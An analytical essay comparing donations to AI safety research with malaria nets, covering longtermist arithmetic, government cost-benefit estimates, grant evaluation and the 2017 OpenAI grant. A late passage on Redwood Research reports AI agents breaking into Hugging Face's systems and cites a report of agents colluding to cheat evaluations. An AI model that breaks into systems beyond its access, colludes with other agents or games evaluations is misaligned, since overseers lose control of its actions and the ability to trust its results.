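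Thorstad considers several ways to defend that case. Later centuries might be more valuable because they hold more people or better lives. If the value of a century grows with the square of the time elapsed, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times the present century when the starting risk is 20%, and almost 50,000 times when it is 0.2%. Donors might also reduce the risk in all future centuries at once, perhaps by founding lasting institutions. But if every century starts with a 20% risk, cutting the risk in all of them by a tenth is worth only five-ninths of the present century. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with an economic model in which a higher risk of extinction makes people discount the future more, which weakens their incentive to prevent extinction.

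### How many people would there be?

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies this reasoning to published estimates, including one by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom argued that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives, assuming that Earth could support a billion people for another billion years. Thorstad replies that this assumes people today can control the risk over the whole period. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, the risk would have to be below about two in a million in each of ten million centuries. A donor can reduce the risk only in this century and perhaps the next few.

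Another mistake is to ignore background risk. Humanity could survive engineered viruses and still die out from another cause. Thorstad reworks a well-known estimate of what spending $250 billion on preventing biological catastrophes would achieve. In one version of the original model, each year of life cost $18 to $50. With a total risk of 20% per century from all causes, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If we also assume that the spending lowers the risk only in this century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000. Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100.

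The remaining mistake is to estimate future population from how many people a planet or galaxy could support, as longtermists often do, rather than from how many children people will have, as demographers do. The average woman now has about 2.3 children, down from more than five in 1965, and in many countries the number is well below two. If the world average settles at 1.66, only 20 billion to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe. Forecasts of birth rates over centuries are very uncertain, and Thorstad notes that digital minds might multiply in a way that people don't, but estimates still shouldn't assume a full galaxy by default.

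These corrections greatly weaken the case for AI safety, but they don't eliminate it. The table below keeps Greaves and MacAskill's assumption that $1 billion cuts the risk by 0.001 percentage points, and changes only the number of lives lost if extinction happens this century. The constant-risk rows use Thorstad's formula and 10 billion lives per century.

| Assumption about the future | Expected lives at stake | Cost per expected life |
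|---|---|---|
| Only people alive today count | 8 billion | $12,500 |
| Birth rates stay low, no later catastrophe | 28–38 billion | $2,600–$3,600 |
| 20% risk in every century | 50 billion | $2,000 |
| 1% risk in every century | 1 trillion | $100 |
| 0.1% risk in every century | 10 trillion | $10 |
| A million years guaranteed | 100 trillion | $1 |

With a 20% risk in every century, counting future people makes safety research about six times as valuable as it would be otherwise, not 12,500 times. That still moves it from well behind nets, which save a life for $5,500, to somewhat ahead. But the gain is too small to make up for the uncertainty about how much risk $1 billion removes, so a donor who accepts Thorstad's arithmetic has to examine the research closely. A donor who expects 100 trillion people could overestimate the research's effect on risk by a factor of 1,000 and still prefer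 it to nets.

### Will the danger pass?

Longtermists can reply that the risk won't stay at 20%. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations pass through a "time of perils", when they have the power to destroy themselves but not yet the wisdom to avoid doing so. If humanity survives this period, it may be safe for a very long time.

Thorstad agrees that this could restore the longtermist case, provided that the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% from then on. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 16 centuries of human life, or 160 if the later risk is 0.01%. With the later risk at 0.1%, the value falls to 2.8 centuries if the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, and to 0.1 if it lasts fifty. Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. It makes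 sense to spend heavily on surviving if the danger ends after a weekend, but if it lasts all year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

Thorstad argues that the usual reasons to expect a safer future are too weak. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser and more united, but says little about how this would make the risk fall so far. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner has a model in which richer societies spend more on safety, much as they spend more on clean air, until the risk approaches zero. Thorstad calls it one of the best arguments available, but objects that it treats consumption as the source of danger, when the risks that worry longtermists most come from new technology. It also assumes that societies spend the ideal amount on safety, and longtermists themselves complain that societies don't. Settling other planets would protect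 people from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk at only one in 10,000 this century. A colony on Mars would probably not stop a hostile superintelligence that had taken over Earth.

This reply does not address whether advanced AI might itself end the dangerous period, the possibility that matters most for someone deciding whether to fund AI safety. *High risk, low reward* sets that possibility aside in a footnote as too complicated for one paper. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism*, likewise rejects only those arguments for a time of perils that "do not appeal to AI".

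*Extinction risk and longtermism* argues that humanity does not have to face the danger from superintelligence again every century. Either such a system is impossible, or people build one and survive the transition, or people build one and don't survive. If they survive, a benign superintelligence might protect humanity from all other dangers.

The first part of this is plausible but does little to support the longtermist case. Ord attributes 10 percentage points of this century's risk to AI. If AI risk disappeared permanently, the other risks would still total about 7% per century, and humanity could expect to last about 13 more centuries. The longtermist case also needs the second part, in which one system keeps every other risk close to zero more or less permanently. That is a strong assumption, and such a system is uncomfortably similar to something Greaves and MacAskill fear, a regime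 that uses AI to make its own power permanent.

Longtermists can also argue that the time of perils doesn't have to be likely. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell says that a 1% chance of enormous stakes is enough to make the expected stakes enormous. The arithmetic is correct. A 1% chance that surviving this century secures 100 trillion lives is by itself worth a trillion expected lives, 20 times the 50 billion in the table. *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a post on Thorstad's blog Reflective Altruism, quotes the argument and calls it the "nontrivial probability gambit", because it assigns a probability to a claim without offering more evidence for it.

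Thorstad has not shown that the chance is below 1%, and "inconclusive" arguments are compatible with a chance well above that. But nobody has shown that it is as high as 1% either, and almost all of the value depends on that guess. The problem gets worse as the imagined futures get larger. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025) defends the longtermist case with the example of a future containing 10^52 people. With that many people, a probability far too small for anyone to estimate would still be enough to support the longtermist case, which raises the separate question of whether donors should act on tiny probabilities at all.

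### If failing to create people wrongs nobody

All of this assumes that it is bad if future people never exist. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. People who are never born don't miss anything, so failing to create them wrongs nobody. Many people who have never heard of this view reason the same way when they decide against having a third child. They don't think they have harmed the child they could have had.

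A donor with this view leaves out the trillions of potential lives and counts only the harm to people alive today. On Greaves and MacAskill's low estimate of the risk, bed nets then save about twice as many lives per dollar as safety research at GiveWell's current prices. With a risk of 5% and the same 1% success rate, safety research is far more cost-effective than nets, at $250 per life if every such catastrophe kills everyone.

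Timing matters more on the person-affecting view than on the longtermist one, because a catastrophe in 2035 would kill nearly everyone alive now, while one in 2150 would kill almost none of them. MacAskill has since told 80,000 Hours that human-level AI within three to five years is a serious possibility. A person-affecting donor who agrees has a stronger reason to fund safety research than one who expects human-level AI next century.

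Greaves and MacAskill think there is also a reason to work on AI safety that doesn't depend on the value of creating lives. After some AI catastrophes, the world would still be populated. A dictator with an army of AI systems could rule a large population indefinitely, or a superintelligence could fill the future with other conscious AIs. If there will be a large population either way, preventing such a future means improving lives rather than creating them.

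Only some versions of the person-affecting view are compatible with this. Any change in the course of history affects who meets whom and therefore which children are born. The people living under the dictator would mostly be different from those who would have lived in a free world, so on a strict version of the view, none of them is worse off. Greaves and MacAskill find that implausible and prefer versions that compare the two populations person by person, even when the individuals differ. On those versions, a miserable future is worse than a happy one of the same size.

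That reply is reasonable, but it supports a narrower set of projects. It favours work on preventing permanent tyranny, or on the welfare of digital minds, over work whose main benefit is to keep the human species going. A person-affecting donor would also need a separate estimate of how much worse off people would be, because Greaves and MacAskill treat each AI catastrophe as at least as bad as extinction in their figures.

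### What should governments pay?

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2024), Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on AI safety even if future generations don't matter at all. They use the same cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. Thornley is a philosopher, and Shulman was an adviser to Open Philanthropy when the working paper came out.

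Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Ord's estimates for the next hundred years are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Together, these give a risk of about 17% for the century, or 1.85% for one decade if the risk is constant. Since the world will have fewer than 9 billion people, each American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years is about 1%. Shulman and Thornley say that is ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

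They propose a package of measures costing less than $400 billion over the decade. Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, and up to $10 billion to AI safety and governance. They expect the package to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They support this figure with a thought experiment rather than deriving it from data, asking readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and to accept that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand.

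The benefit to Americans then follows in a few steps:

- A cut of 0.1 points in the risk of catastrophe lowers each American's chance of death by about 0.055 points, because at least five-ninths of people would die.
- Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 expected lives.
- At $7 million per life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
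- If the benefit arrives only at the end of the decade, discounting it at 7% a year leaves $646 billion.

The benefit is more than one and a half times the cost. About 80% of the benefit, $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, and that alone is enough to justify the package. Shulman and Thornley think these assumptions are too cautious. If the package cuts the risk by 0.5 percentage points, a higher value per life and a lower discount rate bring the benefits to more than 20 times the costs.

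Shulman and Thornley also argue that governments shouldn't use the longtermist argument instead. If the loss of future generations outweighs everything else, a government should accept extreme sacrifices today for a tiny reduction in the risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to fund underground colonies whose residents could rebuild civilisation. Voters would reject this, and Shulman and Thornley think they would be entitled to. In their view, governments should fund such projects only as far as citizens are willing to pay. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 each a year, the total would be $1.65 billion a year.

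### Why a donor's answer can differ

Shulman and Thornley make a good case that the American government spends too little on preventing catastrophes. But this spending, like the 1% of GDP that Charles Jones argues for, may be good value for a government and still be a worse use of a donor's money than buying bed nets.

The package costs about $2.2 million per American life saved. Counting everyone in the world, it costs $80,000 per life, since cutting the risk of 5 billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points saves 5 million people in expectation. Nets save a life for $5,500. Even under the more optimistic assumption of a 0.5-point cut, the package costs $16,000 per life, almost three times as much as nets.

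The AI part of the package might be more cost-effective than the rest. To match bed nets, its $10 billion would have to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by about 0.036 percentage points. That is more than a third of the cautious estimate for the whole package, for a fortieth of the money. A reduction that large is possible, given how little governments have spent on AI safety, but Shulman and Thornley don't estimate the effect of the AI measures separately, so a donor can't tell from their argument whether to expect it.

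Unlike governments, donors don't need voters' consent to spend their own money on people who may live in a million years, so the objection to longtermism as public policy doesn't apply to them. They can also pay for campaigns that persuade governments to act, which Shulman and Thornley encourage. A successful campaign could move far more money than the donor gave, but its chance of success would need a separate estimate.

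So someone who counts only people alive today could accept Shulman and Thornley's whole argument, vote for a government that promised to fund the package, and still donate their own money for malaria nets.

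## How can a donor tell whether a safety grant worked?

Whether AI safety research is a better use of donations than malaria nets depends mostly on how much the next billion dollars would reduce risk, and nobody has measured that. Past grants offer some evidence, because if earlier research achieved a lot, more of it probably will too. Checking past results works fairly well for nets. For AI safety research, donors can check the early steps between the money and the result, but not the last step, which is whether the research reduced risk.

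### From grant to result

Delivery counts, household surveys and randomised trials support GiveWell's estimate of the deaths averted by nets, and outsiders can check its reasoning. Giving What We Can, which recommends places to donate, did this in 2023 and found mostly minor problems, though it noted how much depended on subjective judgement. *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators* describes another review, after which Giving What We Can kept GiveWell on its list.

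Suppose a funder pays a researcher to find a way of detecting when an AI model is lying. After a year the researcher has written a paper, and others can test the method. The funder will have more trouble finding out whether the method will work on more capable models, or whether an AI company changes its plans because of it. If a company does change its plans, nobody can observe whether the original ones would have ended in catastrophe. Even a catastrophe wouldn't show that the grant failed, because research that lowered the risk from 6% to 5% would have been worth a great deal, and the disaster could still happen.

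A safety grant's outputs are better evidence of failure than of success. The grant probably achieved little if other researchers can't reproduce the result or nobody uses the method. But even if every company uses the method, the grant may have made the world safer or the method may give false confidence. Donors can check outputs to help them avoid bad grants, but not to work out how many bed nets a good grant is worth.

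### Hits-based giving

A month before Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority, Karnofsky (2016) argued in *Hits-based giving* that a funder should accept many failures in return for a few enormous successes. He was willing to back projects that were more than 90% likely to fail if the payoff was large enough.

Karnofsky gave historical examples of funders who could not have pointed to strong evidence in advance. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the farming research behind the Green Revolution, which some people credit with saving more than a billion lives. Katharine McCormick was reportedly the only funder of crucial early work on the contraceptive pill. Karnofsky also argued that good evidence takes years of well-funded work to produce, so a funder who insists on it will mostly back ideas that others have already explored.

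That argument is sound, but it gives donors little protection against a funder who is wrong. Suppose a funder expects one grant in ten to succeed. Ten failures in a row would have a 35% chance of happening, so they would be weak evidence against that estimate. Forty-four in a row would have less than a 1% chance, and by then the funder should admit that the estimate was too optimistic. But a funder who expected one success in a hundred could attribute a hundred straight failures to ordinary bad luck, since they would have a 37% chance of happening.

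Even this slow test works only if the funder can recognise a success. Karnofsky compared hits-based giving to venture capital, where investors lose money on most companies and earn it back on a few. Investors can see their profits, and McCormick could see the pill go on sale. An AI safety funder whose grant prevents a catastrophe sees nothing happen, just like a funder whose grant was useless.

The examples also come from people who looked for successes afterwards, so they show that big hits occur but not how often. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* (December 2016), Wildeford proposed a study to find out and offered $1,500 to have it done. Karnofsky acknowledged that outsiders would often think the funder overconfident and underinformed, and that they might be right. He wrote mainly for large donors who could study a subject closely. He said Open Philanthropy's published explanations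 would not always persuade small donors who didn't already trust it.

### Putting a number on outputs

Some people have tried to compare safety projects by what they produce, without estimating the effect on extinction. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, chose videos because viewing figures are easy to get. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

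adjusted minutes = views × video length × share watched × audience × fidelity × message

The last three terms are judgements. The audience score is 1 for a random person and could reach a billion if the only viewer were the American president. Fidelity is how well the video gets its point across, compared with videos by Robert Miles, an early AI safety YouTuber. The message score runs from −1 to 1, depending on how much the donor agrees with the video's message.

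Good channels produced about 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. Paying people the average world wage to watch would buy 10 minutes per dollar, and a Super Bowl advertisement would buy about 24, not counting the cost of making it. These figures suggest that good channels reach people cheaply.

The scores are also sensitive to their inputs. Michaël Trazzi, one of the creators, replied that the study had understated viewing of Trazzi's short videos by an order of magnitude and overstated their cost. Correcting both raised the score from 18 to 389. Abramovitch welcomed data corrections but insisted on counting unpaid working time, which put the cost at $26,000 instead of Trazzi's $8,000. Combining Trazzi's viewing figures with Abramovitch's cost gives a score of about 120. The two also disagreed about quality. The study gave Trazzi's longer YouTube videos a combined weight of 0.2, while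 Trazzi proposed 2.7. People will probably disagree far more about the value of a technical paper than they do about views and wages.

Minutes watched also don't measure whether the videos made the world safer. Three people told Abramovitch that they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos, and their work may matter more than millions of minutes watched by people who did nothing afterwards.

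In an earlier attempt, in 2023, the non-profit Center for AI Safety counted research instead, using models to measure training programmes in quality-adjusted research years. One unit is a year of work done now by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as making AI models resist deliberately misleading inputs. A professor's year of work counts as 10 units and a PhD student's as 0.1.

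*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* explains the method with a hypothetical programme that spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist for 58 years, and would otherwise have worked on something irrelevant to safety. The programme therefore adds 10 × 0.02 × 58 = 11.6 research years, or 58 per $1 million. The full model also adjusts for ability, topic, people leaving the field and the lower value of later research.

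| Programme | Cost | Research years added | Per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship for high-school students | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Exceptional scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |

On these figures, stipends are about 70 times as cost-effective as the high-school fellowship. But the modellers described their assumptions as "first-pass guesses" and had not discussed the inputs for the fellowship with its main organisers. They assumed research loses 20% of its value for each year it is delayed, so work done ten years from now counts for about a tenth as much as work done today. The student group ranks first if this discount rate is very high and ties for last if it is very low. *Cost-effectiveness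 of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) applied the same models to a prize and to conference events.

The models rightly subtracted what participants would have done anyway, but they were based on very little data.

### Who would have joined anyway?

Holton and Yagudin's *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp* followed 101 people who took part in three online camps, which put newcomers to the field into small teams for a research project. Afterwards, 21 participants published work on AI or AI safety for the first time. Holton and Yagudin set aside those with earlier research experience and found eight who had plausibly changed course as a result of attending. They concluded that 5–10% of participants became safety researchers because of the camp, at a cost of roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per additional researcher.

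That would be cheap, but a survey of participants shows that the cost could be much higher. Only 24 people answered, and four of them called the camp pivotal. If it wasn't pivotal for anyone who didn't answer, the rate falls to four in 249, or 1.6%, and each new researcher costs about $38,000 to $190,000. The camp's organisers commissioned the assessment, and the directors of the firm that carried it out were former participants, though Holton investigated independently. The assessment also had no comparison group and did not try to judge the quality of the new researchers' work.

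MATS, a larger fellowship that pairs about 120 people with mentors in each round, is one of the successes Coefficient Giving cites. According to Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), MATS reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports a similar figure from a survey with a 46% response rate. Of the 72 people who answered, 78% were working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. If none of the people who didn't answer were working on alignment, the true share would be 36%. It is probably a good deal higher than that, but 78% may be too high because alumni with successful careers in the field are the most likely to reply. *Where do MATS alumni go?* gives the same warning about a 2025 survey with 123 respondents.

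The main problem, which even a perfect response rate would not solve, is that people apply to MATS because they already want to do this work, and many would have found another way in. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* calls MATS one of the most transparent programmes in the field, but points out that its survey had no comparison group and combined "possibly" and "probably" into one answer about what alumni would have done otherwise.

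MATS could get a better answer by comparing the last applicants it accepted with the first ones it turned down. The two groups should be similar, so any difference in their later careers would mostly be due to the programme. Until 2026 each research stream chose its own fellows. MATS now reviews applications centrally, which should make the comparison easier. The study would cost little compared with the programme itself, and funders could make it a condition of their grants.

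### Reviews of the funds

Donors who can't assess projects themselves can give to a fund, but they then need to know whether its managers choose projects well. Giving What We Can tried to find out in 2023 by reviewing two funds that support AI safety alongside work on other catastrophic risks.

Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report*, examined the Emerging Challenges Fund, run by the donor advisers Longview Philanthropy. Townsend read internal documents, including at least part of the reasoning behind six of Longview's past grants or investigations, and checked whether staff had considered what could go wrong and who else might fund the work. The process looked solid. But Giving What We Can, which carried out the review, had spent only about ten researcher-days on each organisation it reviewed, including planning and meetings, and had itself started the fund a year earlier. Townsend disclosed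 this. Townsend also saw only one grant that Longview had investigated thoroughly and then left unfunded.

The other fund was the Long-Term Future Fund, run by EA Funds. The reviewers thought it had strong applicants and a good basic process, but was slow to reply to applicants and recorded too little of its reasoning. They recommended both funds, partly because they knew of no clearly better option. They were judging how the managers worked and could not say what the grants had achieved. Townsend noted that experts in the field often disagree about whether a grant is good or bad on balance.

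Both funds are now closing. *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* says Giving What We Can approached eight possible replacements in 2026 and found only one ready for review, a fund for nuclear weapons policy. Giving What We Can plans more reviews in early 2027. The Long-Term Future Fund's successor launched in August 2026 with new managers. Giving What We Can's *Transformative AI Fund* lists the new fund but does not recommend it, because it has no track record yet. EA Funds describes the new fund's grants as "tolerant of failure". For now, small donors who choose it have to trust its managers' judgement.

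### Why there is no GiveWell for AI safety

No organisation publishes rankings of AI safety charities with the detail GiveWell gives for health programmes. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026) found no impact-focused evaluator covering AI risks except Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving. *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (Trazzi, 2025) asked why, and several people who make or study grants replied.

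Michael Dickens, who writes about where to donate, said that anyone could produce a rough estimate, but readers would dispute the invented inputs, and small changes to them would change the result a lot. He still thought people should try more often. Claire Zabel, who had worked at GiveWell before moving to AI safety at Open Philanthropy, said that estimates go out of date too quickly. A research topic can fall out of fashion within a few years, and a group that works with one political party may lose most of its value after an election. One study that GiveWell relies on took eight years from start to publication, longer than many AI safety organisations have existed.

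Chen, whose organisation Manifund helps donors find projects, gave different reasons: the field is small, people share their opinions privately, and criticising colleagues in public takes a thick skin. Chen added that large funders gain little by publishing their analyses, since they will get money anyway and might embarrass themselves. A Longview staff member said that it does use cost-effectiveness estimates when advising donors who give more than $100,000 a year.

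Dickens and Zabel show why nobody can estimate a cost per life saved for AI safety, as GiveWell does for other charities. Chen's reasons are much weaker grounds for asking less of AI safety charities. A public evaluator could still report whether a project finished what it promised, who used the results and what the staff would otherwise have done. The researcher Neel Nanda suggested estimates based on a stated worldview, so that donors who expect powerful AI soon and donors who don't could each see what their money might do. By April 2026, Manifund had published the YouTube study and had nothing similar planned.

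### The successes funders point to

A funder can predict a problem correctly and still spend money on it badly. Coefficient Giving's Alexander Berger told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that its early bets on AI safety had "aged really well". Coefficient Giving was right that AI would become powerful and that its risks would attract wide attention, but showing that its grants worked takes separate evidence.

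In its 2025 appeal for other funders, Coefficient Giving lists successes but no failed grants, so donors can't use the appeal to work out a success rate. The organisation does admit that it was slow to increase its funding for technical research as AI improved.

One of the successes is Cybench, a set of hacking tasks that Percy Liang's group at Stanford University developed with support from Coefficient Giving. AI companies have used it to test models before release, so the grant produced something useful. Without it, they would probably have relied on other tests. TakeOverBench, a website that tracks dangerous abilities in AI, chose Cybench over several alternatives, but says that one from Meta would be equally valid if it had recent results. Cybench also became too easy within about two years, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved every task in Anthropic's tests. Axios' *AI's hacking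 skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes newer tests from several companies. The grant may have helped by giving developers and governments a good common test sooner, but that benefit is more likely to be temporary than lasting.

The case that grants worked is stronger for Epoch AI. It publishes data on the computing power, cost and abilities of AI models, which the British government and the 2025 International AI Safety Report have cited. Companies have little reason to collect such data and give it away, so much of it might not exist without donors. But nobody has shown that a government or company made a safer decision because of the data.

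One case is Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they try to evade their safeguards. Coefficient Giving granted it $36,566,000 in November 2025, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI let outside researchers investigate. According to METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, two of its staff and Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises. OpenAI did not pay them, though SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that they used about $400,000 worth of its computing credits.

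The public learned more about a serious incident because independent experts were available at short notice. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers warned better security alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. But Greenblatt was one of three investigators, and METR, which had him under contract, might have found someone else. The investigation also came after the breach, so it can only reduce future risk, and only if companies act on it.

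Redwood's earlier research may be the better argument for funding it. The British government's AI Security Institute now works on the same methods, and a government assigning its own staff to an idea is better evidence than a citation. Berger says that organisations like Redwood clearly wouldn't exist without philanthropy. That is plausible, but another philanthropist might have paid for some of the work, and governments might have reached the same ideas later. To save as many lives per dollar as nets, the $36.6 million grant would have to lower the risk of extinction by about one chance in 1.2 million. Redwood's record makes a reduction of that size easier to believe, but no audit of its work could confirm it.

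## Is AI safety a different kind of cause?

Nobody can confirm that a safety grant has reduced the risk, which is one reason to judge AI safety research by different rules from malaria nets. Some critics go further and say that funding it is a different kind of giving altogether, and would be even if the results were easy to measure. They usually raise their objections separately, but together the objections make an argument like this:

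1. Donors can fairly compare two gifts by the good each dollar does only if both gifts are very unlikely to do harm, pay for something that nobody else ought to be paying for, and help other people instead of the donor.
2. Malaria nets meet all of these conditions.
3. AI safety research meets none of them. It may speed up a dangerous technology, AI companies could pay for it, and it protects donors and their families.
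4. Donors therefore can't fairly compare AI safety research with malaria nets, and should treat it as a different kind of cause.

The third premise is partly true, but these features set AI safety apart only if other causes lack them, and pandemic preparedness, climate policy and vaccine research have many of them. The first premise is also open to doubt, because a gift that might do harm, for example, may simply deserve a lower estimate of its value.

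### The OpenAI grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, then a small non-profit founded two years earlier. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, but Open Philanthropy proposed general support of $10 million a year for three years. Karnofsky would also join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance.

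OpenAI was an odd choice for a funder worried about AI, because it spent most of its effort on making AI more capable. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains that the partnership with OpenAI mattered more than the money. If AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than organisations that worked only on safety. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and encourage safety research. Open Philanthropy received no shares.

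The grant page also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisers in deciding that OpenAI and DeepMind were the most suitable partners, and it consulted them again about the grant. It did not state whether Amodei and Christiano took part. The disclosure let readers see the conflict of interest, but it did not replace an independent opinion.

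Critics objected within weeks. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, though it was only 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI expected to have. If $30 million was enough to help OpenAI grow, Hoffman argued, Open Philanthropy was paying to speed up a dangerous project. If it was too little to matter, OpenAI must have wanted something else, which Hoffman thought was an endorsement. The grant would convince people who wanted to help with AI safety that OpenAI was a good place to do it. One reader replied that OpenAI already had famous founders and all the staff it wanted. Another pointed out that OpenAI's backers had only pledged the $1 billion, so $30 million might be a large share of the cash it had.

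Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, has defended the grant to OpenAI on a forum for effective altruists. Moskovitz thinks OpenAI would almost certainly have started without it, and would probably have raised its next round of money and set up its for-profit company sooner, or received more from its other backers. Moskovitz hopes the grant slowed the AI race and is "quite skeptical" that the grant sped it up.

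Another forum user compared AI research to drawing balls from an urn. Suppose each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough. If OpenAI could otherwise have afforded only 30 draws, the grant would have raised its chance of a breakthrough from 26% to 45%. If it could otherwise have afforded 1,000, a breakthrough would have been almost certain and the grant would have made no real difference. Moskovitz, a director of another AI lab, Vicarious, thought this was a bad analogy, having seen investors keep paying for research because they liked the story and saw modest progress.

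In *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, Patel put the criticism to Karnofsky in January 2023. Karnofsky agreed that faster progress leaves less time to prepare, and that this is bad. But he thought OpenAI had also set some important precedents and probably cared more about the risks than whatever company would have taken its place. His general policy was to look hard for downsides before making a large grant, and to make it if the upsides still seemed larger.

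The influence that came with the grant didn't last. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after Daniela Amodei helped found Anthropic, a rival company. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year. In November 2023, Toner and three other directors dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Altman returned within days, and Toner left the board.

OpenAI had rich backers, so the grant money probably didn't speed up AI by much. The endorsement may have mattered more, but nobody has measured its effect. Outsiders can't judge the benefits either, because Moskovitz was unsure how much anyone could legally reveal about Karnofsky's work on the board. More than nine years later, donors still can't tell whether one of the field's largest early grants did good or harm.

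That uncertainty is more serious than the ordinary risk of wasting money. At $5,500 a life, $30 million spent on nets would save about 5,500 people. To match this, the OpenAI grant had to lower the risk of extinction by about one chance in 1.5 million. If it raised the risk by the same amount, the expected loss was about 5,500 lives.

### Safety research that makes better products

Amodei and Christiano also worked at OpenAI on a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People choose the better of two answers from an AI model, many times over. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then use its predictions as the reward for training the first model to give the kind of answers people prefer.

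Christiano saw training with human feedback as a basic safety method, and hoped it would lead to ways of supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check. It also made the systems more useful to customers. OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, whose success after its release in November 2022 helped start a race between Google and Microsoft. One critic guessed that ChatGPT did as much for AI development as $10 billion of extra investment, and gave human feedback most of the credit.

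Christiano disagrees. He thinks ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use, OpenAI had designed it for conversation, and the public hadn't noticed how good AI models had become. In his view, training it on examples of good conversations would have worked almost as well. He guesses that his own work at OpenAI brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

He also argues that other people would have developed human feedback before long. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, from the safety-focused AI company Conjecture, lists this among the dangerous arguments for doing work that makes AI more capable. Conjecture replies that markets aren't efficient, so rivals don't always pick up a useful idea as soon as it becomes available.

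Neither side has measured the speed-up. If rivals would have developed training from human feedback a year later, then OpenAI's work brought both the safety benefit and the commercial benefit forward by a year. It would be inconsistent for a donor to count the first in full and dismiss the second as inevitable. The work helped safety overall only if safety researchers gained more from having the method early than they lost by having less time. Christiano thinks they did, because researchers need to build a simple method before they can find out where it fails. His view is plausible, but it depends on how well they used the extra time with the method.

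Pandemic research carries a similar risk. Shulman and Thornley note that scientists still alter viruses and bacteria in ways that make them deadlier or more contagious, and that laboratories have released dangerous germs by accident. Vaccine researchers may have to handle such germs too. So a donor who funds research to prevent the next pandemic could, with very bad luck, help to cause it.

Climate donors face less of this danger, partly because they keep their distance from the industry. The blog Astral Codex Ten points out that two of the biggest AI safety teams were inside DeepMind and OpenAI, while environmental activists treat fossil fuel companies as opponents. People at the AI companies would say that building AI and making it safe go together, as building aeroplanes and preventing crashes do. But the comparison works only if they know how to prevent the crashes, and many safety researchers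 think nobody yet knows how to make superintelligent AI safe.

### Do malaria nets do harm too?

The second premise, that nets are very unlikely to do harm, also has critics. In 2024 Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford University, attacked effective altruism in *WIRED*. According to John Q's *Wenar on why you shouldn't try to help poor people* (2024), the article's central premise is that development aid generally does more harm than good, whether it comes from governments, older charities or effective altruists. One of Wenar's examples is that people sometimes fish with mosquito nets, which may lead to overfishing.

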